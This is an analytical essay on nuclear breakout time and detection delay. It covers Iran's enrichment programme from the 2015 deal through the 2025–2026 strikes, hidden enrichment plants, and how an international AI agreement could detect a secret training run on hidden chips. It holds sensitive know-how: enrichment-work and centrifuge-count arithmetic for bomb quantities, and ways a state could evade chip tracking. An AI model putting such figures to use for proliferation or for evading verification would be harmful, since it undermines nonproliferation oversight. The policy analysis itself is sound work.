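The table gives T in months for different numbers of centrifuges and different uranium stocks. The figures for natural uranium and for a plentiful low-enriched stock come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The figures for a 300 kg stock come from the calculation above.

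| IR-1 centrifuges | Natural uranium only | With 300 kg of low-enriched gas | With plentiful low-enriched gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 (allowed to enrich) | 12 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 6,104 (allowed to be installed) | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

With 5,060 machines, a plentiful stock shortens T by about nine months. Raising the number of machines to 9,000 without any stock shortens it by only five months. Adding 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m machines, which Heinonen rated at 5 SWU a year each, would double the permitted plant's capacity and halve T. The deal required Iran to put its IR-2ms into storage.

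The level of enrichment matters even more than the size of the stock. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Most of the enrichment work is therefore done long before the uranium reaches weapons grade. Starting from 60%, and discarding waste at 20%, a plant needs only about 60 SWU to produce a significant quantity. Even the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed could do that in four or five days, not counting the time to set them up.

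Some estimates of breakout time were lower than the official one. Shortly before the deal, Heinonen calculated seven to eight months, but he used the terms then under discussion, which were 6,500 centrifuges and a 500 kg stock. Adjusting his figures to the final terms gives about ten or eleven months, which removes most of the apparent disagreement.

The Belfer Center brief raises a more serious objection. The surplus centrifuges stayed intact in storage at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and the brief considers it plausible that Iran could reinstall them within 45 days. With 9,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms running, Iran could turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for a bomb in four to five months. But the IAEA was monitoring the storage continuously, so it would have detected the move at the start of the 45 days.

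### How quickly inspectors would notice

The IAEA sets targets for how soon it should detect a diversion of nuclear material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activities:

| Material | Detection goal | Time to turn it into metal bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 1 month | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds |
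| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 1 year | 3–12 months |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, which assume that the state already has the necessary plants and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times. The goals leave little or no time to respond, and for pure highly enriched uranium, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time.

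All the enriched uranium that the deal let Iran produce fell in the category with the longest detection goal, one year. If inspectors had only just met that goal, the detection delay (D) alone could have lasted as long as the breakout time (T).

The deal therefore provided for much faster detection at declared sites. Instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals reported their status to inspectors. The IAEA could visit Natanz daily. Because Iran had agreed not to enrich above 3.67%, a higher reading would be a breach, and inspectors would not need to show what the uranium was for. Inspectors also monitored centrifuge rotors and uranium ore concentrate to make it harder for Iran to divert either to a secret plant.

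Hibbs and Persbo (2015) judged in *Verification in Iran* that Iran would need years, if not decades, to secretly divert enough material from its declared plants, because the plants were small. The continuous instruments would also often remove the need for the laboratory tests that account for most of Heinonen's three-month estimate for detecting a concealed violation.

The system had an early test in 2016, when Iran exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Iran argued that the number was only a guideline. According to the Arms Control Association (2021), inspectors noticed the excess quickly, and the Joint Commission, the deal's oversight body, confirmed that the limit was binding.

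### Access disputes and the return of sanctions

If the IAEA suspected work at an undeclared location, it first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer did not settle the matter, the agency could request access, which started a 24-day clock:

- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or an alternative.
- The Joint Commission then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight members could decide, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.
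- Iran had 3 days to comply.

Critics worried that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. Hibbs and Persbo thought that traces of any uranium handled there would survive, but that Iran might remove a few unused centrifuges without leaving evidence. The larger weakness is that the 24 days began only when inspectors requested access. Before that, D depended on whether intelligence could tell inspectors where to look.

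A party that accused Iran of a violation could take the dispute to the Joint Commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board for another 15, and back to the commission for up to 5. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council. Under a procedure known as "snapback", the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions.

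The two stages together took 65 days, provided that the parties did not agree to extend them. Heinonen's detection times, with two weeks for the IAEA's board to act, give these totals for a violation at a declared plant:

| | Open violation | Concealed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and confirmation | 14 days | about 90 days |
| IAEA board | 14 days | 14 days |
| The deal's dispute process | 35 days | 35 days |
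| Security Council | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 93 days | about 169 days |
| Left from 12 months | about 9 months | about 6½ months |

For a suspected secret site, the 24-day and 65-day procedures add up to 89 days from the request for access.

On paper, then, sanctions would return well before T. But R ends only when a countermeasure takes effect, and restored sanctions would not themselves stop Iran's centrifuges. Iran ignored most provisions of the earlier resolutions that the Security Council adopted between 2006 and 2010, and the deal came only in 2015. A government already rushing to build a bomb would probably not give in to sanctions within six to nine months, so the remaining time was more useful for negotiating under threat or preparing a military strike.

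Using the sanctions procedure, the main countermeasure, could also make detection harder. Iran had stated in the text of the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. Those included the online monitors and daily access, which were the best source of warning.

### From the American withdrawal to June 2025

Iran kept to the limits for the first few years. In April 2018 Mike Pompeo, about to become US Secretary of State, testified that he had seen no evidence of violations. On May 8, 2018, President Trump nevertheless announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose its sanctions. Exactly a year later, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said Iran would stop observing some of its commitments.

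Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, and the agency verified and reported them. The estimates below come from US officials and agencies, the Arms Control Association and, for February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*.

| Date | Event | Estimated T |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Iran is still observing the limits | about 1 year |
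| July 2019 | The IAEA verifies the first breaches | |
| January 2020 | Iran declares that it no longer accepts operational limits; France, Germany and the UK open the dispute process | |
| February 2020 | | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) |
| June 2020 | Iran enriches to 4.5% with over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines | 3–6 months |
| December 2020 | | 3–4 months |
| February 2021 | Iran ends the deal's additional monitoring | |
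| March 2022 | | as little as 1 week |
| June 2022 | The IAEA removes its JCPOA cameras and other equipment at Iran's request | |
| May 2025 | | probably less than 1 week |

Detection worked well at first. The three European governments stated on January 14, 2020 that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The delay was therefore about six months, even by the strict definition of D, which requires a finding that others accept. If the three governments had then followed the written timetable without extensions, UN sanctions could have returned in late March 2020, when T was still three to four months.

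The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government took action under the dispute process. The Europeans started the UN procedure only in August 2025, more than six years after the first verified breach and about two months before the procedure was due to expire. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

In the meantime, breakout time (T) had become shorter than the detection delay (D). In Heinonen's worst case, detecting an open violation would take two weeks, so even an immediate response could come too late to stop a one-week breakout. Detection had also become less reliable. The IAEA still inspected declared nuclear material under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and says it cannot restore that knowledge.

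Iran had reached this position gradually. Heinonen had warned of such a "creep-out" before the deal, noting that Iran's stock had stayed above the level set by a 2013 interim agreement. Each step shortens T a little but is not itself a dash for a bomb, so no single step seems to justify a drastic response. After enough steps, T may be too short for anyone to respond to a dash.

### Whether the response was the weak link

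The record suggests that the deal was weaker at responding to breaches than at detecting them. Inspectors reported the breaches while breakout time was still long enough for the sanctions procedure to finish, and the parties had written that procedure so that no single country could block it. Better monitoring in 2019 would have changed little, because the other parties already knew what Iran was doing.

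The main objection is that the deal had already been broken by the time Iran exceeded the limits. Iran justified exceeding them by citing the deal's passage on reimposed sanctions, and the US government accepted that under the deal's terms "Iran may cease performing commitments in whole or in part". France, Germany and the UK rejected that reading. But they were trying to save the deal, and restoring UN sanctions would have given Iran another reason to abandon it. The United States had already reimposed its own sanctions, so it had less left to threaten Iran with.

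The withdrawal also complicated the use of snapback, an automatic penalty that can still be delayed or blocked by disputes over who may trigger it. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that it could still start the procedure because the resolution named it as a participant, but its attempt did not bring the sanctions back. When the Europeans acted in 2025, they faced the objection, set out in a letter published by the United Nations (2025), that the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure.

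This objection seems right about the causes. We cannot infer from these events how quickly the six powers would have responded to an unprovoked dash in, say, 2017, when they were still united and T was a year. But the events do show that the extra time a long T allows is little use if the parties cannot agree on who broke the agreement first and are unwilling to respond.

Breakout time measures what a state could do, not what it has decided to do. Iran's became short, but Iran did not use it to build a bomb, and US intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that it was not building a nuclear weapon. Davenport interprets the early breaches as pressure for sanctions relief, since Iran made them openly and could reverse them.

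Iran could dilute or export uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about running more advanced models. State Department officials estimated that even if Iran had returned to all the deal's limits, its breakout time would have stayed below one year.

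## Hidden enrichment plants and Iran without inspectors

The one-year benchmark covered only the plants that Iran had declared. Iran began building its two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret, and IAEA inspectors discovered neither. Both became public years after work began but before they were enriching uranium, so other governments still had time to respond.

### Natanz and Fordow

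Iran began centrifuge research in the mid-1980s and started building at Natanz around 2001. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, former American officials have said the United States already knew about at least some of the secret work, but it is unclear for how long. Inspectors first visited in February 2003. Their investigation uncovered 18 years of covert activity, including a 1991 import of natural uranium that Iran had never declared, according to Adler's *Iran and the IAEA*.

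Iran had no centrifuges running when the investigation began. By August 2010, it had 3,772 enriching uranium. At one SWU per centrifuge a year, even these would have needed 16 months to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, or about four months from an ample stock of low-enriched uranium. The exposure of Natanz in 2002 therefore came years before the plant could have produced enough material for a weapon.

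Agreeing on a finding took much longer than exposing the plant. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Adler writes that leading European governments and Russia feared an earlier finding could lead to war, as had happened in Iraq. By the strict definition, the detection delay (D) lasted at least four years, and Natanz was public knowledge for three of them. France, Germany and the UK had already persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003. The suspension held, with interruptions, until Iran restarted its centrifuge work in early 2006.

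It is not obvious when Iran's violation began. Under the rules in force when Iran started building, it did not have to give the IAEA design information until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new plant, so building Natanz in secret was not by itself a breach, although using undeclared uranium was. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. That rule makes secret construction a violation, so other governments can object years earlier.

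Iran announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the 180-day rule, and later used this to defend its silence about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. The IAEA's legal adviser rejected the general argument because Iran could not change the rule on its own. The United States, Britain and France made Fordow public in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years.

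Iran said it decided in 2007 to build Fordow, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. As of November 2015, Iran had still not given the IAEA all the information the agency had requested about the decision. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges and contained none when inspectors first saw it. Fully equipped, it could have produced a bomb's worth of material in about 20 months from natural uranium, or in five months from low-enriched uranium diverted from Natanz. Enrichment began there around the end of 2011, more than two years after the plant was exposed.

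Some of Iran's early work stayed hidden far longer. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains. That conclusion came about two decades after the programme ended. The delay probably did little harm, but only because Iran had stopped. The agency found no evidence that a secret programme was still running.

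### Other hidden programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear cases since 1991 in which other countries uncovered secret nuclear work that went beyond basic research: Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | What exposed it | Was there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | UN inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War, helped by a defector and satellite images | Yes, but only because Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait |
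| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence, including photographs from inside the building | Yes; Israel bombed it before it started operating |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009, after about a decade of purchases abroad | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists | No; North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices |

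Israel destroyed the building in Syria in September 2007, before there was any finding that other countries accepted. The IAEA concluded only in May 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor. If Israel had waited for the agency, the reactor could have been running for years by then.

The table leaves out programmes that nobody has found, so it probably makes detection look better than it is. Allison and Herzog use the known cases to check how often states start secret programmes. Excluding Iraq and North Korea, which began before 1991, they count two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. If outsiders find only half of all such programmes, the true rate is twice that, but the list of known cases would look the same. South Africa shows that a state can complete a secret weapons programme. It built six nuclear weapons and admitted to them only in 1993, after dismantling them, although foreign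 agencies had long suspected a programme.

### Why late detection could still be early enough

A state building a secret enrichment plant has to excavate or convert a site, buy special steel and vacuum pumps, and test its machines, all before it has any material for a bomb. Satellites can photograph the digging, and customs officers or spies may notice the purchases. Allison and Herzog add that outsiders may be able to detect a plant's emissions once it is running.

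In 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on centrifuges at Natanz, although Iran said it had not yet brought any nuclear material there. Most of the traces probably came from Pakistan on second-hand parts that Iran had bought years earlier through the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The parts helped inspectors work out where Iran's technology came from.

Construction at Fordow resumed in 2006. Even a full plant fed with uranium from Natanz would not have had enough material for a bomb before about the middle of 2012, so the breakout time (T), counted from when construction resumed, was about six years. The plant was publicly exposed after roughly three years, which left nearly three more for a response. The actual margin was larger because Iran installed its centrifuges slowly, though it might have moved faster if nobody had been watching.

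An enrichment plant does not always take long to build. North Korea told American visitors that it had started work on the Yongbyon plant in April 2009 and had just finished it, about 19 months later. It had put 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building at a site that satellites watched closely. Siegfried Hecker, one of the visitors, concluded that North Korea must have built and tested centrifuges somewhere else first. A state with experienced engineers and spare centrifuges can build its next plant faster and with fewer purchases that might reveal it. Iran now has the engineers, and the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

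### How the IAEA lost sight of Iran's uranium

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on June 13. Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined about a week later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating.

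Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three main sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. But Iran's foreign minister had told him on the first day of the attacks that Iran had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Iran may have moved some of it before the bombing.

The IAEA pulled out its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law on July 2 suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, including reports on the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not touched.

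The return of UN sanctions undid much of this. France, Germany and the UK completed the snapback procedure on September 27. On November 20 the board demanded full information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, blaming the sanctions and the board's resolution.

On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment or how much uranium remained at the bombed sites (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, 2026). The news came as American and Iranian negotiators finished a round of talks without a deal. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency then stopped nearly all its work in Iran. Since then the only facility it is known to have inspected is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

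Diplomacy has not restored inspections. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad and began detailed nuclear talks in Switzerland, according to Iran Herald's *Trump's Iran gamble now enters its hardest phase*. That month Grossi said inspections of the nuclear sites were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites.

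In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. According to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Iran also said that it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, and that it wanted assurances that nobody would misuse information about its programme. Washington had recently offered up to $20 million for such information. Iran understandably worries that inspection reports could help someone choose targets. But as long as nobody can check the uranium, the United States and Israel have a stronger reason to keep threatening Iran.

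The IAEA still does not know the Isfahan plant's location or condition, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the 2025 attacks targeted. Although Iran has technically declared the plant, it is hidden in practice.

### How long Iran would need now

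Before the attacks in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In June 2026 the agency said it could no longer give the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). The 2025 estimate is therefore only the last known value, and some of the uranium may now be buried, damaged or somewhere else.

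If all the enriched uranium survived, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching it further to 90% while discarding waste at 20%, as in the earlier calculation, would yield enough for about nine bombs. Grossi has spoken of as many as ten.

By the IAEA's measure, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before it took any further step. A hidden hall with 200 centrifuges as capable as the IR-2m could do the remaining 60 SWU of enrichment for a first bomb in about 22 days. That is one-fifteenth as many machines as Iran planned for Fordow. The calculation assumes that Iran has working centrifuges, can reach the uranium and can set up the plant without a long period of testing. Even so, it shows that outsiders could count on little of the warning that excavation and large purchases used to give.

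Public estimates vary partly because they measure different things:

- Steve Witkoff, the White House envoy, said in February 2026 that Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, according to The Washington Times (2026). That would have been reasonable before June 2025, when the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* put the time at days. It is hard to reconcile with the destruction of the known plants unless Iran had a secret one ready.
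- For a complete weapon, US intelligence agencies estimated three to six months before the 2025 attacks and about nine months to a year afterwards, as reported in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The 2026 war did not change the estimate, according to Middle East Eye (2026).
- The nuclear experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis also thought Iran could build a weapon within a year, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*.
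- Acton later put the chance that Iran will have a bomb within three years at 50%, in Bateman and Acton (2026), in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*. This is a forecast of what Iran will choose to do as well as what it can do.

The estimate of nine months to a year seems the most useful, though it depends on whether Iran can recover the uranium. The podcast with Acton describes the stock as intact in deep tunnels. The IAEA, more cautiously, believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to confirm this. There is also no public evidence that Iran is racing to build a weapon. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to dig it out.

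### A short breakout time with no limit on detection

By November 13, 2026, inspectors had been unable to check this stock for 17 months, though they should normally check it every month. If Iran had started work on a bomb in July 2025, it would have finished in July 2026 even on the slower American estimate, without a single inspection of the material. An undetected bomb is unlikely, because foreign intelligence agencies are watching Iran closely and have often penetrated its programme, but no schedule guarantees that they would notice in time.

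Without inspections, D has no upper limit, so analysts can only estimate the chance that D + R will be shorter than T. Suppose intelligence agencies would produce a convincing finding every six months on average, and a prepared military response would take one month. If T is the nine to twelve months needed for a complete weapon, the formula used earlier, 1 − e^(−m(T − R)), gives a 74 to 84% chance of a finding in time. If the response has to come before Iran makes weapons-grade material in a small secret plant that is ready to run, T is under a month, so the chance is zero. The six-month and one-month figures are invented, but the gap between the two results would remain under many other assumptions.

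The 2025 attacks roughly doubled the American estimate of the time Iran would need to build a complete weapon, adding about six months, but they also ended inspectors' regular access to the enrichment plants. With that access, inspectors would probably have noticed a move to 90% enrichment quickly, though Iran could still have finished a one-week dash before anyone responded. Whether the extra six months are worth the loss of inspections depends on how well intelligence agencies can replace the inspectors, and there is little public evidence on that.

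A government that doubts it will get a warning may attack without waiting for one. Whatever else motivated the war in February 2026, it started when inspectors could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. Even if Iran is doing nothing with the uranium, it cannot prove that without letting inspectors in.

Moving the uranium abroad would lengthen T and make fast detection less important. In November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Later that month, negotiations were stuck over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido*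 (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister was open to a deal that kept the uranium in the country and respected Iran's needs.

Diluting the uranium inside Iran might meet that condition. Taking it from 60% to 3.67% would raise the enrichment work needed for a first bomb about twentyfold, to some 1,200 SWU. The same 200 centrifuges would then need over a year instead of three weeks. Inspectors would first have to find and measure the uranium.

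### Will AI help to hide nuclear programmes or to find them?

Allison and Herzog expect AI to help both states that hide nuclear programmes and those trying to detect them. Language models could replace some of the experienced engineers a secret programme needs, for example in arranging centrifuges, and 3D printing could let a state make parts it would otherwise have to buy abroad. AI can also search satellite images for new construction and trade records for suspicious orders. They worry that commercial demand will continuously improve the tools useful for hiding a programme, while governments tend to upgrade detection only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991.

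Their simulation gives hiders and detectors a score each. Detectors start at 50 and hiders at 20, reflecting a judgement that detection is currently ahead. The hiders' score H after t years is

H = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where g sets the speed of improvement and 120 is the ceiling. In the three scenarios, the initial doubling time is about 36, 25 or 7 months. Detectors gain 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. With a large investment programme, they gain 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and their tools become more sensitive to the difference between the scores. If G is the hiders' score minus the detectors', then without the investment programme

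chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G)).

The chance is close to 100% at the start and 55% when the scores are equal, and it never falls below 10%. States attempt secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year. In some runs, that rate can rise up to fourfold once hiders are far ahead, because more states are tempted to try. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

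| Improvement in hiders' tools | Usual upgrades | Large investment | Usual upgrades, more states tempted | Large investment, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Medium | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless AI improves very fast, in which case governments would do better to control access to the technology and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The advice may be sound, but the simulation adds little support for it because the results follow closely from the assumed scores. Even with the large investment, detectors reach only 82 points while hiders can reach 120, so better detection is bound to lose in the fast scenario. It wins in the slow scenario partly because the simulation stops at ten years, when hiders have 80 points and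 detectors have 82. By the same formula, hiders would take the lead about four months later.

The slow scenario also assumes that language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which the best models had already passed by late 2026. Hiding a plant has not necessarily become easier at the same speed, because AI cannot remove the need for uranium, buildings and electricity. Allison and Herzog include the ceiling for that reason. They present their model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

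The model's starting point for detection is also optimistic, because it is based partly on the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That goal makes most sense for material that inspectors already know about, and they had not known that Natanz or Fordow existed.

The simulation does not model time within each programme, which is its largest omission for judging whether detection is timely. It counts a plant as detected whether someone finds it during excavation or a week before it produces enough material for a bomb. AI could make detection more likely and still leave less time to respond if it shortened construction by more than it shortened D.

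## A secret AI training run on hidden chips

To train a forbidden AI model in secret, a state would need many chips, a place to keep them and a lot of electricity. How soon it could finish depends mainly on how many chips it hid. There is no real case to study, so estimates of its breakout time (T) come from arithmetic and scenarios.

### How long the computing takes

The length of a training run is the total work divided by the speed of the chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. A realistic useful speed is 4 × 10^14. With N chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes

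10^27 / (N × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 / N seconds.

That is roughly eight years on 10,000 chips, 290 days on 100,000 and 58 days on 500,000.

How long a secret training run would take to break an agreement depends as much on the agreement's compute limit as on the number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take.

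| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 290 days | 58 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 1.6 years |

A state with 10,000 hidden chips could break a 10^24 limit in about three days. No inspectorate could find and stop a run that short, so an agreement with a low limit has to prevent anyone from gathering the chips.

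Leading developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, so it is hard to say how 10^27 FLOP compares with the largest current runs. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, offers a rough comparison. In it, a fictional leading company has trained a public model with 10^27 FLOP, and its new data centres will be able to train one with 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. At the speed assumed above, the larger run would need about 1.9 million H100s. The scenario gives 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore use about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4, but it might only match what leading companies already have.

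### What better algorithms change

T also shrinks as researchers find methods that need less compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A state with only 10,000 hidden chips would then do better to wait than to start at once. If the run would take L years today and the state waits t years before starting, it finishes after

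t + L / 3^t years.

When L is 7.9 years, the state finishes soonest if it waits about two years before starting the run. The run then takes 11 months, so the state finishes in just under three years instead of eight. If the compute needed falls more slowly, by half each year, the state finishes in just under four years. With 100,000 chips, waiting does not help at either rate of decline, because the run already takes less than a year.

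After two years at the faster rate, the same capability takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could then train the model openly under a 10^27 limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and with each reduction, more sites, including smaller ones, could break it.

### Collecting the chips and building the site

A state also has to get the chips without anyone recording where they went. Chip smuggling shows that this is possible on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so on the median estimate more than half of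 the smuggled chips have not been publicly documented.

That is more than enough hardware for a 58-day run, but it probably belongs to many different owners. The smugglers were also evading American officials, not inspectors that both governments had agreed to admit.

The United States may sometimes find a site without knowing how its chips arrived. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report that the US government believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on banned Nvidia chips. Officials thought the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If they were right, they had identified the region, but this became public only after DeepSeek had trained the model.

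If a state needs a year to collect 500,000 chips and another year to build a site and install them, T is about 26 months, and the training run takes only the last two. Both one-year durations are guesses. With 100,000 chips, T is nearly three years.

A state that expects an agreement can do much of this before signing. If it has already hidden the chips and finished the building, its first violation is leaving them out of its declaration, and T may be only 58 days from then. Governments can therefore gain a good deal of time by starting to count chips before the agreement takes effect.

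### Tracking chips

AI chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Once an agreement took effect, inspectors at these companies could follow each new chip to a monitored data centre, which would stop a hidden stock from growing.

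Chips that companies sold earlier are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. They use that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A state that somehow held all of those chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

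Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes two ways to check. In the first, inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. In the second, servers in known places send signals to a chip, and theechip's response time shows its approximate location. The second method needs no visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake its responses. Inspectors could start counting chips at once, while the electronic method probably needs more secure hardware.

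### Finding a building

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Rows of cooling towers beside a building that small are unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to establish the size at which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better.

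Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts, about what 500,000 H100s would draw. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They say there is little evidence on deliberate concealment. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no method of finding hidden sites.

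### People who might talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three monitor the chips, using built-in security features, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. These three are mainly useful at sites that inspectors know about, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around them until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

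The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. They could expose a hidden site or cheating at a declared one, and governments could start using them soon. It is hard to predict how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project with 500,000 chips needs suppliers, builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. A small project needs fewer people, so a state could choose them more carefully.

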